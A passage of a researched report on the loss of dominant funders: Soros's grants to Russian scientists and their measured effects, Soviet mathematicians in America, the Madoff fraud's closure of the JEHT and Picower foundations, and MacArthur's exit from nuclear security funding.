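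The foundation alone supplied 12.6 per cent of spending on basic research in Russia in 1994 and 13.6 per cent in 1995. Vladimir Fortov, who ran a new Russian state fund for basic research, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995, though this was a rough guess from an interested party. Official figures put the foreign share of all Russian research and development at under 5 per cent that year, but they include applied and military work, which few foreign donors would fund.

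### What the grants did

More than 28,000 scientists received the $500 grants. They had published more to begin with than the scientists who didn't receive them, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the grants' effect. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, instead used the three-paper eligibility rule to focus on scientists who had only just qualified or only just missed.

In her 2011 draft, she explains the method with two imaginary Moscow physicists of about the same age. Both published two papers in 1992. The first had published another paper in 1988 and the second in 1987, so only the first could get a grant. Nobody knew in 1988 that the date would matter, and there is no reason to expect the two physicists to differ in talent or determination. If scientists like the first did better after 1993 than scientists like the second, the grant is the likely reason.

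Ganguli therefore sorted scientists by the year of the earliest of the three papers that could count towards a grant, and looked for a jump in their later output between 1987 and 1988. One complication is that the rule did not perfectly predict who got money. Many scientists who qualified never applied, and some who seemed to fall short appear in the records as recipients, partly because of errors in matching names. The share with a grant was 11 per cent just below the cutoff and 26 per cent just above it. To find the effect of actually receiving a grant, she scaled up the jump in output:

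$$\text{effect of a grant} = \frac{\text{jump in output at the cutoff}}{\text{jump in the share of scientists with a grant}}$$

Scientists just above the cutoff published about 0.4 more papers between 1994 and 1997 than those just below it. Dividing 0.4 by 0.15 gives roughly 2.6 extra papers per grant. A regression that also controls for career length gives 1.9. The table shows her main estimates, which count scientists as still in science if they published at least one paper during the period.

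| Outcome | Average just below the cutoff | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 more |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | 2.9 more |
| Still in science, 1994–1997 | 60% | No clear effect |
| Still in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | 41 points higher |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | No clear effect |

A single payment more than doubled the output of scientists whose eligibility depended on one paper, from 3.5 papers to more than 8 over nine years. Ganguli calculates that Soros paid about $100 for each additional paper. The effect peaked in 1999 and 2000, six or seven years after the money arrived, and by 2005 it was indistinguishable from zero. She repeated the analysis with a hypothetical four-paper rule and found no jump, which makes it less likely that the method produced the result.

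The benefits were greatest outside Moscow, where a grant raised the chance of still being in science in the mid-1990s by 38 percentage points. In Moscow, a grant had no clear effect on that chance, although it did seem to reduce emigration among scientists who kept publishing. The estimated reduction of 32 percentage points can't be right, since only about a tenth of all the scientists just below the cutoff emigrated.

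That impossible figure suggests a wider weakness in the estimates. Of the scientists just above the cutoff, 55 per cent were still publishing in 1998 to 2002, against 50 per cent of those just below, a difference of 6 points before rounding. Dividing that difference by 0.15 raises it to about 40 points and magnifies any error almost sevenfold. The main analysis also groups scientists by just nine publication years, too few for reliable margins of error. A simpler comparison of the 929 scientists closest to the cutoff suggests that being eligible, whether or not they took the money, raised their yearly output by about 20 per cent, though even this result is only weakly significant. The evidence that the grants helped is good, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

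### Why such small grants could matter

The grant was worth a year's salary, which explains why it helped in 1993, but not why recipients were still publishing more at the end of the decade. Ganguli suggests that it helped some scientists get through the worst of the crisis and stay in touch with their research communities until conditions improved. It may also have raised their reputation or persuaded them that more money would come. This is plausible because leaving science is hard to reverse. While a scientist spends two years at a trading company, his equipment decays and his colleagues disperse.

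The lack of other money was just as important. Studies of research grants in rich countries usually find small effects because many rejected applicants find another funder. The grants also had less effect in Moscow, which had more foreign donors and better jobs outside science. Similarly, the American laboratories that had a second NIH grant lost nobody when the first was late.

The Soviet state had also already paid to train the scientists and build their institutes, so $500 could keep a mature researcher at work whose education had cost far more. Ganguli concludes that grants can have high returns when there is little funding relative to the number of skilled people. This implies that bridge funding is worth most soon after a collapse, before those people have scattered. Her data cannot be used to test this directly, because all the emergency grants went out in the same year.

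The $1,000 team grants had a different effect. Ganguli matched 1,027 team leaders who won them with similar scientists who had narrowly lower scores. The winners published about 8 per cent more, but among scientists who were still publishing, 21 per cent of the winners emigrated, compared with 16 per cent of the others. She thinks the money may have kept the winners productive enough to stay attractive to foreign employers. If so, a donor that supports the best people in a collapsing field may be helping some of them emigrate.

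Comparing scientists just above and below the three-paper line measures the grant's effect only for scientists near that line. They had published about four papers each between 1978 and 1986, while the average scientist in Ganguli's full sample published nearly 17 between 1978 and 1993. A scientist with thirty papers might have stayed in science without the $500, or taken a job at Princeton despite it. A weapons designer whose work was secret might not have had three publications to list. Multiplying the extra papers by 28,000 would therefore not give the programme's total effect. Ganguli also counted papers without examining their subjects, so the study cannot show whether the grants preserved the old Soviet research agenda.

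Recipients became less impressed with the foundation over time. In a 1995 survey, almost a quarter of them thought its programmes prevented brain drain. By 1998, after the programmes had ended, nearly all of them believed the foundation could not solve the problem, and most saw its effect as temporary. Their doubts about emigration were reasonable, since Ganguli found no clear overall effect on it. But far more scientists left research for other jobs inside Russia, and the grants seem to have helped most by reducing that loss.

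### Soviet mathematicians in America

The effects of scientists' emigration are unusually clear in mathematics. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians who had been active before 1990. About 1,050 of them emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States. Those 336 had been much more productive than the mathematicians who stayed behind, publishing an average of 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 8.

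Decades of isolation had led Soviet and American mathematicians to specialise in different subjects. Soviet mathematicians needed special permission to publish abroad, and the authorities opened their letters. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. American mathematicians had chosen their subjects without knowing that the Soviet Union would soon collapse. When it did, some of them suddenly had very talented new colleagues in their own speciality, while others hardly noticed the change.

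Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier papers matched the Soviet mix of subjects. They then estimated an equation that can be written in simplified form as

$$y_{it} = a_i + b_t + \theta\,(\text{After}_t \times \text{Overlap}_i)$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of papers that mathematician $i$ published in year $t$, $a_i$ accounts for each person's usual output, and $b_t$ accounts for changes that affected everyone. $\text{After}_t$ is 1 from 1992 on and 0 before. The number of interest is $\theta$, the additional change for someone whose work overlapped completely with Soviet mathematics. The full version also accounts for years of experience.

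Borjas and Doran found that $\theta$ was about −0.13 papers a year; it would have been positive if the new ideas had been the main effect. Over the 17 years to 2008, someone with complete overlap would have lost 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Few people overlapped completely, and someone with an overlap of 0.3 would have lost about 0.7 papers.

American mathematicians in Soviet-style fields also became less likely to write a highly influential paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

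This result is surprising, because American mathematicians did learn from Soviet research. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, for help and found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990. But the number of university posts did not keep up with the number of good candidates. In 1991 the unemployment rate among new mathematics PhDs in America reached an unprecedented 12 per cent, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified recent immigrants as a leading cause.

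The comparison between fields rules out a general slump in American mathematics as the explanation, but not a separate decline in the Soviet-style fields, which could have happened if, for example, American defence cuts hit differential equations harder than statistics. The timing still makes competition the most likely cause.

American mathematicians responded by changing subjects. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2012) followed those whose first paper was in one of the ten most popular Soviet fields. In the 1980s, 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers were outside those fields, and by 2005 about half were. Their chance of writing outside those fields rose by about 12 percentage points after 1992, relative to other American mathematicians. New mathematicians also avoided Soviet-style topics.

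The influx of émigrés had almost no effect on the choice of subject among the most productive mathematicians, roughly the top 1 per cent, who had published nearly four papers a year. Mathematicians with tenure were also less likely to try a new area for the first time. Those who changed field took longer to produce their next paper, and the wave of first-time moves began only about five years after the émigrés arrived.

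The loss of a dominant funder in one country therefore changed the research agenda in another, without any funder asking for the change. Finding jobs elsewhere for a field's researchers also has limits as a way of rescuing them. The émigrés kept working, but unless somebody pays for additional posts, some of the people they compete with will have to stop.

### Peer review inside the old Academy

Reformers in Moscow hoped that the crisis would break the Academy's hold on basic research. The Academy's leaders had discredited themselves by staying silent during the failed coup of August 1991, and a rival Russian academy had already formed. Under its early plans, the new academy would have no research institutes and would not pay its members. If it had prevailed, research might have moved to the universities or to a separate network of institutes.

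The Soviet Academy of Sciences and the new Russian academy merged in the winter of 1991–92. The old one contributed 750 members and the new one 147, and the combined Academy kept all the institutes. Boris Saltykov, the science minister until 1996, wanted stronger universities, but he thought it would be dangerous to dismantle the old system before there was anything to replace it.

New state funds introduced competition for research money. After Russian officials visited the NSF and the NIH to see how they worked, the government created the Russian Foundation for Basic Research and then, in 1994, a similar fund for the humanities. Researchers could now apply for money without going through their institute directors. Directors had some reason to accept this, because a grant typically brought their institute an extra 15 to 20 per cent for overheads.

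The new funds were popular but small. In surveys, support among Russian scholars for competitive, peer-reviewed grants rose from 75 per cent in 1993 and 1994 to 86 per cent in 1995. Yet the two funds together distributed only about 7 per cent of the government's spending on civilian research, and the Academy's budget was four or five times as large. Academy institutes also won 60 per cent of the basic research fund's grants. In 2001 that fund's average grant for a whole team was about $2,800.

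Dezhina and Graham seem right to regard foreign foundations mainly as "demonstration models" that showed Russians another way to distribute money. The emergency grants showed that a funder could pay scientists directly, and the number of recipients, 20,763 by one count, became a popular estimate of how many Russian researchers deserved support. But the funding crisis did not by itself produce a new system. The institution that had received the old block grants survived, and most of those grants continued.

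Foreign donors had more influence on what people studied. Most private foundations preferred the social sciences, the humanities and causes such as ecology and civil society, and only a few paid for natural science. Dezhina and Graham call the foundations' role crucial in environmental research, gender studies and work on ethnic relations. Western governments' priority was to keep weapons scientists from selling their skills to hostile states. By the end of the decade, joint projects with foreign partners made up more than a third of Russian basic research. These projects favoured teams that already had contacts abroad, so the gap between strong and weak laboratories grew.

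Graduate students also shifted toward economics and law. Between 1992 and 1999 their number grew by a factor of 1.4 in physics and mathematics, but by 3.5 in economics and 4.6 in law. Foreign money can explain only part of that shift, because the Soviet state had neglected and distorted the social sciences and a market economy needed lawyers.

The many donors still left gaps in funding. Several foundations closed their travel grant programmes at about the same time, while many of them started programmes for young researchers. As a result, middle-aged scientists had fewer opportunities than younger ones, and only 6 per cent of Moscow researchers in one survey attended an international conference every year.

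### After Soros

Soros had always meant his foundation to be temporary. According to The Scientist's *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*, he expected other donors to take over with more permanent grants, and when he began to scale the foundation back, its staff's main concern was that they had not. The foundation closed in 1996. Soros gave $5 million towards a successor, the US Civilian Research and Development Foundation, which concentrated on joint projects between Russian and American teams. The MacArthur Foundation started a programme in 1997 to build research centres in Russian universities, and the Carnegie Corporation and the Russian education ministry helped pay for it.

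The foreign share of Russian research spending rose after Soros left, from about 5 per cent in 1995 to 17 per cent in 1999, and there was no second collapse. The 1999 share was higher than in any other country, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Most of this money came as contracts rather than grants, so foreign funders were buying research as well as supporting it. Part of the rise may also reflect the rouble's fall in 1998, which made each dollar worth more in Russia.

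By 1999 government budgets supplied only half of Russia's research money. The effective number of funders was about 2.8 if each of the other broad sources counts as a single funder, and about 4 if they are treated as many tiny funders. Both figures are far above the Soviet 1.06, but the number rose mainly because the state paid so much less.

As the state began to recover, it delivered the full science budget for the first time in 1999, and the number of researchers rose by 0.8 per cent after years of decline. It also began to direct research more closely. Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, made defence research a priority, and his government planned to pay students in defence-related subjects four times the usual stipend. He also said that the two grant-making funds needed more control and that the government should choose their priority areas. In 2001 the funds had to register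 as government organisations.

Russian suspicion of foreign donors had persisted. Nationalists and security officials periodically accused the foundations of spying, although scientists and senior politicians rejected the charge. Nationalists also attacked Soros over liberal reforms to the teaching of history, even though Russians had designed them.

In 2001 the Academy's leadership ordered its institutes to monitor their researchers' foreign contacts more closely. Soros briefly considered ending all his philanthropy in Russia. The Academy withdrew the order and issued a milder one, which two Academy members said mostly concerned technology with military uses. Soros approved his full Russian budget for the following year.

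## The Madoff fraud closes two major foundations, 2008 and 2009

The American charities that relied on the JEHT Foundation had no warning that its money would end, whereas George Soros had announced from the start that his money for Russian scientists would last two years. JEHT, a New York foundation named for Justice, Equality, Human dignity and Tolerance, was one of very few large funders of work to reduce imprisonment in the United States. On 11 December 2008 federal agents arrested the investment manager Bernard Madoff. Four days later JEHT announced that it had stopped all grants and would close at the end of January.

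### Steady returns and no warning

Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones and reported profits that did not exist. Such a scheme can look healthy for decades, but it collapses suddenly when investors ask for more than new deposits can cover. Hadassah, a women's Zionist organisation, first put its loss at $90 million, but it had invested only $33 million and the rest was fictitious profit.

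US private foundations must normally spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. Madoff reported gains of 12 to 15 per cent with hardly a losing month, so a foundation that invested with him could apparently pay its grants and still grow. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal's Wake* (2009) cites the journalism professor Mitchell Zuckoff, who thought Madoff valued foundations as clients because they rarely made large withdrawals. At least five foundations announced within days of the fraud's exposure that they would close, and a research group in Minneapolis counted 90 that had kept some of their assets with him in 2007.

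Most of those 90 survived because they had other assets. The Jewish Community Foundation of Los Angeles had less than 5 per cent of its money with Madoff and kept its commitments, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2008). The Carl and Ruth Shapiro Foundation had nearly half of its money with him and still promised to pay what it owed. JEHT's donors and the Florida-based Picower Foundation, with reported assets of about $950 million, had entrusted almost everything to him.

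Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator, had tried to get the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Madoff, and several investors had stayed away because they could not understand his strategy. But charities don't usually investigate their donors' investments, and public records would not have helped them much, because Picower's tax return showed a large endowment that existed mainly on Madoff's statements.

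JEHT had no endowment. Jeanne Levy-Church and her husband Kenneth financed it with an annual gift from investments that her father had first made with Madoff more than three decades earlier, according to a New York Times report quoted in Grits for Breakfast's *JEHT Foundation closure a blow to criminal justice reform* (2008). A grantee could have found out that JEHT depended on one couple, but probably not that the couple's fortune depended on a fraud. JEHT's staff seem not to have known either, since the foundation announced a $4.15 million pledge to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large public policy charity, two days before Madoff's arrest.

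### What JEHT left unpaid

JEHT had 24 employees and gave $26.4 million in fiscal 2006, according to Youth Today's *Madoff Scam Claims JEHT, Picower Foundations*. Mark Schmitt, who had worked at Soros's Open Society Institute, wrote in The American Prospect that when JEHT began in 2000, it and Open Society were the only large foundations seriously involved in criminal justice. Ford, MacArthur and a few others also funded criminal justice work, and part of JEHT's budget went to human rights and elections. JEHT therefore dominated some projects within criminal justice reform, but it did not dominate the field as the Soviet state dominated science.

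Robert Crane, JEHT's president, wrote to grantees that they could keep any money they had already received, but that the foundation could not pay outstanding grants or the rest of multi-year ones. How much a grantee lost depended largely on how recently JEHT had made the grant. Daily Kos (2008), a liberal blog, published JEHT's list of grants. Many were one-year grants from 2004 and 2005 that should have ended long before, although the blog assumed that every grant on the list would be cancelled. The more serious losses were on new multi-year grants, such as $2.25 million over three years for the Innocence Project, which uses DNA evidence to free wrongly convicted prisoners.

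Gramlich (2009) reported in *Corrections funds vanish in Madoff scandal* that many grants had gone to state governments for projects such as DNA tests for prisoners in Texas and housing for former prisoners in Kansas. The table shows what happened to five of JEHT's commitments. The figures for the three states come from InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles non-profits.

| Project | Promised | Unpaid | What followed |
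|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, help for people leaving prison | $4.7 million | $0.3 million | JEHT had paid for most of the pilot |
| Michigan, a similar programme | $6 million | $1.6 million | The legislature paid the missing sum |
| Wisconsin, a study of the courts | $573,000 | $322,000 | The state lost over half the grant |
| Pew, research on how elections are run | $4.15 million | Over $3 million | Pew continued, but more slowly |
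| Equal Justice Initiative, legal work | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | The group could not take on new cases |

Reporters at the time recorded cuts and delays far more often than projects that ended. Michigan Public (2013) reported that Michigan's programme was still finding homes and jobs for former prisoners that year. Pew could continue its elections project without JEHT because it had put in $14 million of its own money, though its president said the research would take longer.

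### One law firm and 53 cases

The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), a non-profit law firm in Montgomery, Alabama, represents people on death row and other prisoners. It had a staff of about 20, most of whom worked for far less than market pay, according to *Madoff scheme cuts funds for inmate program* (Woodruff, 2009). EJI (2009) said in a statement that JEHT was its largest funder and supplied nearly 25 per cent of its budget. In December 2008 the firm was waiting for the first payment of a three-year, $1.5 million grant, which was meant to cover costs from that year, but the payment never came.

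A firm can survive the loss of a quarter of its budget, but JEHT's money was concentrated in one EJI programme, which challenged life sentences without parole for crimes committed at 13 or 14. The new grant would have paid for 85 per cent of it. An organisation can thus look well diversified while one of its programmes depends almost entirely on a single funder. EJI as a whole had an effective number of funders of at least 4, since no other funder gave it more than JEHT did. For the programme, the number was at most 1/0.85², or about 1.38, even if all the other donors were tiny.

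By April 2009 EJI had 20 of these cases in court and 53 more that it had identified but could not afford to pursue, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009). Its director, Bryan Stevenson, had asked other foundations for help and received nothing. EJI called its campaign the only one of its kind in the country, so probably no one else would take the other 53 prisoners' cases. The campaign survived, and in 2012 Stevenson won *Miller v. Alabama*, in which the Supreme Court banned mandatory life sentences without parole for crimes committed before age 18.

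### Emergency money for one year

Help came quickly for a few well-known groups. Within weeks the activist group MoveOn raised $635,000 from its members for four charities that had lost grants, including Human Rights Watch. The Open Society Institute and Atlantic Philanthropies matched that amount. Atlantic's *The JEHT Fund* records that the foundation then put $2.46 million into a one-year emergency fund for organisations that it and JEHT had both supported. The Public Welfare Foundation gave $200,000 to the Vera Institute of Justice, a research group that had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009.

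These grants add up to about $3.9 million, or 15 per cent of what JEHT gave away in 2006. The true total was probably higher, because Open Society also planned to help JEHT's grantees but would not say how much it would give. "Nobody wants to fund emergencies," Atlantic's president, Gara LaMarche, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. "But sometimes you have to." Still, neither Open Society nor Atlantic committed to replacing JEHT's money in the long term, and Atlantic's fund was open only to groups it already supported.

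Atlantic and Open Society could help partly because they had come through the financial crisis well. Soros made $1.1 billion from his hedge fund in 2008. Atlantic's endowment fell by about 15 per cent, less than most, and it planned to spend everything by 2020 anyway. Jewish foundations, many of which had lost money to Madoff or in the stock market, discussed a bridge-loan programme at a meeting that December but could not agree on a common response.

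Human Rights First, a New York advocacy group, lost funding from both JEHT and Picower within days. JEHT had just promised it $800,000 a year for three years, and Picower was giving it $250,000 a year. The two foundations had different founders and mostly different interests, but the money behind both was invested with Madoff. Human Rights First laid off 11 of its 68 staff and planned to cut its budget by more than 20 per cent.

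The fraud was only partly responsible for these cuts. Human Rights First had already cut $800,000 from its budget because of the recession the week before Madoff's arrest. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cut 36 jobs, but it would probably have cut most of them anyway, since the $1.5 million it lost from JEHT and Picower was spread over four years and its annual budget was more than $100 million. The ACLU's director also feared that Madoff's victims might sue to recover gifts the charity had already received.

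JEHT's staff also lost their jobs, and there is little record of where they went. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *'We Have to Be Ever Vigilant'* (2020), Helena Huang, a grant officer, advised foundations and led a coalition of community groups in Oregon before returning to criminal justice grantmaking in 2017 at a $100 million fund. Her case shows that a field can get experienced people back, though her return took eight years and depended on a new donor.

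### New funders and the case for saving money

Large sums began to reach criminal justice reform around 2010, a year or two after JEHT closed, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why Criminal Justice?* (2020). Open Society gave the ACLU $50 million in 2014 for a campaign to halve the number of people in prisons and jails. MacArthur started a five-year, $75 million programme on local jails in 2015. Charles Koch's foundation supported reform from the political right, and donors with new fortunes from technology and finance also began to give. Inside Philanthropy found in a database of grants that by 2019 the three largest funders were Ford, MacArthur and the foundation of the former hedge fund manager John Arnold and his wife Laura, though the funders disputed some of the database's figures for later years.

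Because the field had so many funders, it could better tolerate one of them withdrawing. Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported Pew's work on prisons and then chose not to renew the grant. It explained that hiring a specialist had led it to change its strategy. A single appointment can change a funder's agenda even when, as in Pew's case, the grantee has done nothing wrong.

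Reformers also talked more about public savings during these years. The clearest record of this concerns justice reinvestment, a policy of spending less on prisons and using the savings elsewhere. It began with Open Society's money during the recession of 2001 to 2003. Its designers pointed to "million dollar blocks", city blocks whose residents cost states millions of dollars a year to imprison, and wanted to spend that money on jobs, schools and housing in the same neighbourhoods. Saving money was part of the argument from the beginning, but the purpose was to repair the harm that mass imprisonment had done to poor black and Latino communities.

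*Ending Mass Incarceration* (Austin, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes how this purpose faded between 2008 and 2012, when Pew and the US Justice Department were the main funders. The published strategy dropped its step about reinvesting in particular communities, and reformers talked more about crime control and stopping released prisoners from reoffending. A 2012 law in Pennsylvania sent much of the expected savings to police and probation departments. Austin and colleagues blame the programme's dependence on state officials, who had to invite it in and pass its bills. Austin and colleagues were not neutral, since several had helped develop the original idea or worked for groups that wanted more radical reform, but the published strategy clearly changed.

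JEHT's closure does not explain this change well. JEHT's stated aims already included "easing the financial burden to society of criminal justice systems", and it had worked with Pew on the Kansas and Michigan programmes. Pew and the Justice Department began supporting justice reinvestment in 2007, before the fraud came to light, and Kansas and Texas passed laws under it that year. If JEHT had survived, it might have paid for more work on prisoners' rights, but it would probably have argued for savings as well.

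The recession explains more. In *Cheap on Crime*, Aviram argues that the 2008 financial crisis let politicians support milder punishment as a way to save money. State budgets were under pressure across the country, including in places where JEHT had never worked, and in 2009 the number of US prisoners fell for the first time in almost 40 years. But the recession can't have started a trend that was already under way in 2007. Falling crime had also made it less risky for politicians to discuss shorter sentences. The recession probably strengthened an argument that reformers had already found useful with conservatives.

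Advocates of criminal justice reform continued to make arguments about rights as well as savings. Michelle Alexander wrote *The New Jim Crow* (2010), which presented mass imprisonment as a civil rights issue, with the help of a Soros fellowship. Marc Levin, who led the conservative campaign Right on Crime, combined the practical and moral cases in the slogan "Come for the savings and stay for the salvation" (quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Work in Progress*, 2020).

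### Picower's scientists

The Picower Foundation gave more than $23 million in 2007 to medical research, Jewish organisations, reproductive rights and other causes. Jeffrey Flier and Barbara Kahn, diabetes researchers at Harvard, were travelling to New York to present their results to the foundation's president, Barbara Picower, when she cancelled the meeting by e-mail (Wu, 2008, *Madoff Scam Hits Harvard Medical School Grants*). They searched for "Picower" and "Madoff" online and guessed why. Four days later, Picower wrote that the foundation had ended all grantmaking.

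MIT's Picower Institute for Learning and Memory had already received the $50 million that established it. *MIT Picower Institute Suffers From Madoff Losses* (2009), in The Tech, reports that the institute lost half of a new $4 million fund for risky projects, which would have given each of its eleven laboratories $150,000 a year for two years. The laboratories kept running on grants from the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biology. Picower's director, Mark Bear, wrote in the institute's *Neuroscience News* (2009) that ten new projects were at risk but the core work continued "unabated". He had reason to reassure other donors, but he also admitted that raising money was taking time away from science.

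Some researchers felt the loss later. Bruce Spiegelman, who studied fat cells at Harvard's Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, had received his $300,000 for 2009 just before the foundation closed. He said in *Madoff Investor Found Dead In Pool* (Mirviss, 2009) that he had noticed no effect for 11 months. By then the money was running out, he had not found a replacement, and he had lost another two years of payments. Surveys taken a few months after a funder's collapse would miss cases like his.

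Universities therefore protected their scientists better than advocacy groups could protect their staff, but they did not protect the most adventurous research. Picower had paid for work that was too risky or too preliminary for the NIH. Kahn, for example, was studying a possible function of fat cells, and she thought federal reviewers would not yet support the work. Bridge funding for this kind of research was scarce. Picower had spent more than $4 million a year on seven scientists seeking new Parkinson's treatments, but the Parkinson's Disease Foundation could offer only $75,000 each to four of them. The laboratories survived, but they probably chose less risky projects.

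The timing also helped scientists, because Congress gave the NIH about $10 billion in extra money in early 2009 to stimulate the economy, and several of Picower's grantees hoped to win some of it. The Picower fortune also survived, because Jeffry Picower had withdrawn billions more from Madoff's firm than he put in. After his death in October 2009, his widow agreed to return $7.2 billion and started another foundation, JPB, which later supported neuroscience at MIT.

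The distinction between science and advocacy only partly explains the difference between the two groups of grantees. Michigan's re-entry programme had no university behind it, but the legislature replaced JEHT's money because the state was already running the programme. Pew could continue its elections research for a similar reason. EJI's work for young prisoners had no such alternative funder, and governments were unlikely to fund it because EJI was suing them.

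## The MacArthur Foundation leaves nuclear security with notice, 2021 to 2024

JEHT's grantees learned four days after Madoff's arrest that their money was gone, while the MacArthur Foundation gave its nuclear grantees nearly three years' notice. It told them by e-mail in February 2021 that it was leaving the field, and it kept paying them until 2023. Nobody lost a promised grant, so whatever harm followed came from the loss of the funder.

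### Four decades of nuclear grants

Philanthropists use "nuclear security" to mean research, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy aimed at preventing nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. The MacArthur Foundation set up a programme for it in 1984, largely because of the personal interest of Jerome Wiesner, a board member who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on science. The foundation has made nearly 2,000 grants since then, worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Some paid for things that other funders would probably have refused. For example, a 1987 grant put American scientists and environmentalists on a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles, to take measurements with their hosts.

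The foundation credits its grantees with many of the ideas behind the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which led to the dismantling of thousands of nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much private money contributed to such successes. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes Mitchel Wallerstein, who once ran MacArthur's international grants, as saying that many analysts thought private support had probably not had a major impact on the end of the Cold War.

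MacArthur became dominant partly because other funders left. Wallerstein counted 75 foundations that made grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the 2000s. MacArthur, Hewlett, Carnegie, Skoll and Ploughshares started N Square, a joint project to find new approaches to nuclear problems. N Square's *After Eight* lists them as five of the largest American peace and security funders at the time. Hewlett made the last grants of its own nuclear security programme in 2014.

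MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic money for groups working on nuclear issues. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates the share at just under a third, or about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors gave each year. Toma led an association of peace and security funders and based the estimate on its database. If MacArthur's share was 45 per cent, the field's effective number of funders was between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on how many donors gave the rest. With Toma's figures, it was between 3.1 and 9.8, if no other funder gave more than MacArthur.

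Even the lower share probably made MacArthur a dominant funder, because only the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave on a similar scale. Toma's map of grants also shows a group of MacArthur grantees that had few other major funders, so the average for the field understates how much they relied on MacArthur.

### The bet on weapons-usable material

In 2015 MacArthur narrowed its work to a few "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit and an ambitious goal. The nuclear one aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and eliminate the world's stockpiles of them. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these materials. Between October 2014 and June 2020 the foundation gave 88 organisations 228 grants towards this goal, worth $100.8 million in total.

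The plan assumed that research and unofficial talks would give officials better ideas and keep rival governments in contact, which would help to stabilise the system of nuclear treaties by 2025. A stable system would then make it possible to negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

In *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) assessed the plan for MacArthur, which had hired their consultancy, ORS Impact, in 2017. They found good evidence for the first step in the plan. Grantees had contributed, for example, to the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and to a decision to study safer fuel for US naval submarines. But the treaty system was considerably weaker than when the programme began. The Trump administration had left the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, and think tanks could do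 little about that. MacArthur's board had reacted to Trump's election by spending more on protecting the treaties, but had not significantly changed its methods or expected results.

Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to a stable system by 2025 unless both world politics and the strategy changed. They were judging one strategy, and their summary does not recommend leaving the field. It lists several opportunities for further work, including on the risks of new reactor designs.

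MacArthur nevertheless said it was leaving because of the missing line of sight. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, found this puzzling and asked in *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* why the board had not moved the money to nuclear work with better prospects.

### A change of leadership

Some people in the field think internal politics mattered more than the evaluation. John Palfrey became MacArthur's president in 2019 and began to review its priorities. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, a smaller foundation devoted to nuclear issues. The board also knew less about the subject than it had during the Cold War. The programme had started because of one committed board member, and these changes left it without a senior champion when the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to close it.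 Krepon wrote more bluntly in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that fashions change in grant-making and MacArthur had grown tired of the subject.

The two explanations are compatible. The evaluation explains why MacArthur gave up on its goal for uranium and plutonium, but not why the foundation left the whole field. Palfrey later defended the exit as a matter of priorities, telling Inside Philanthropy that a foundation has to end programmes to change with the times and support a more diverse set of grantees. Still, the people who blame internal politics were not in the boardroom, and some of them depended on MacArthur's money.

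The foundation also pointed out that its Big Bets had always been temporary. But according to a footnote in its own later evaluation, the nuclear programme ended earlier than originally planned. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said he had not expected the exit and didn't think anyone he knew in the field had either, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*. Hewlett's programme was also meant to be temporary, but the foundation set no exit date at the start (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015), so grantees had no date to plan around.

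### Thirty million dollars for four aims

MacArthur spent another $30 million on final grants, which it called a capstone and finished awarding in June 2022. Most of the money went to four aims. The foundation's evaluators later rated progress on each aim on a four-point scale of none, some, mixed and good, from lowest to highest.

| Aim | Money | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
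| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power to fight climate change | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support the field's main organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

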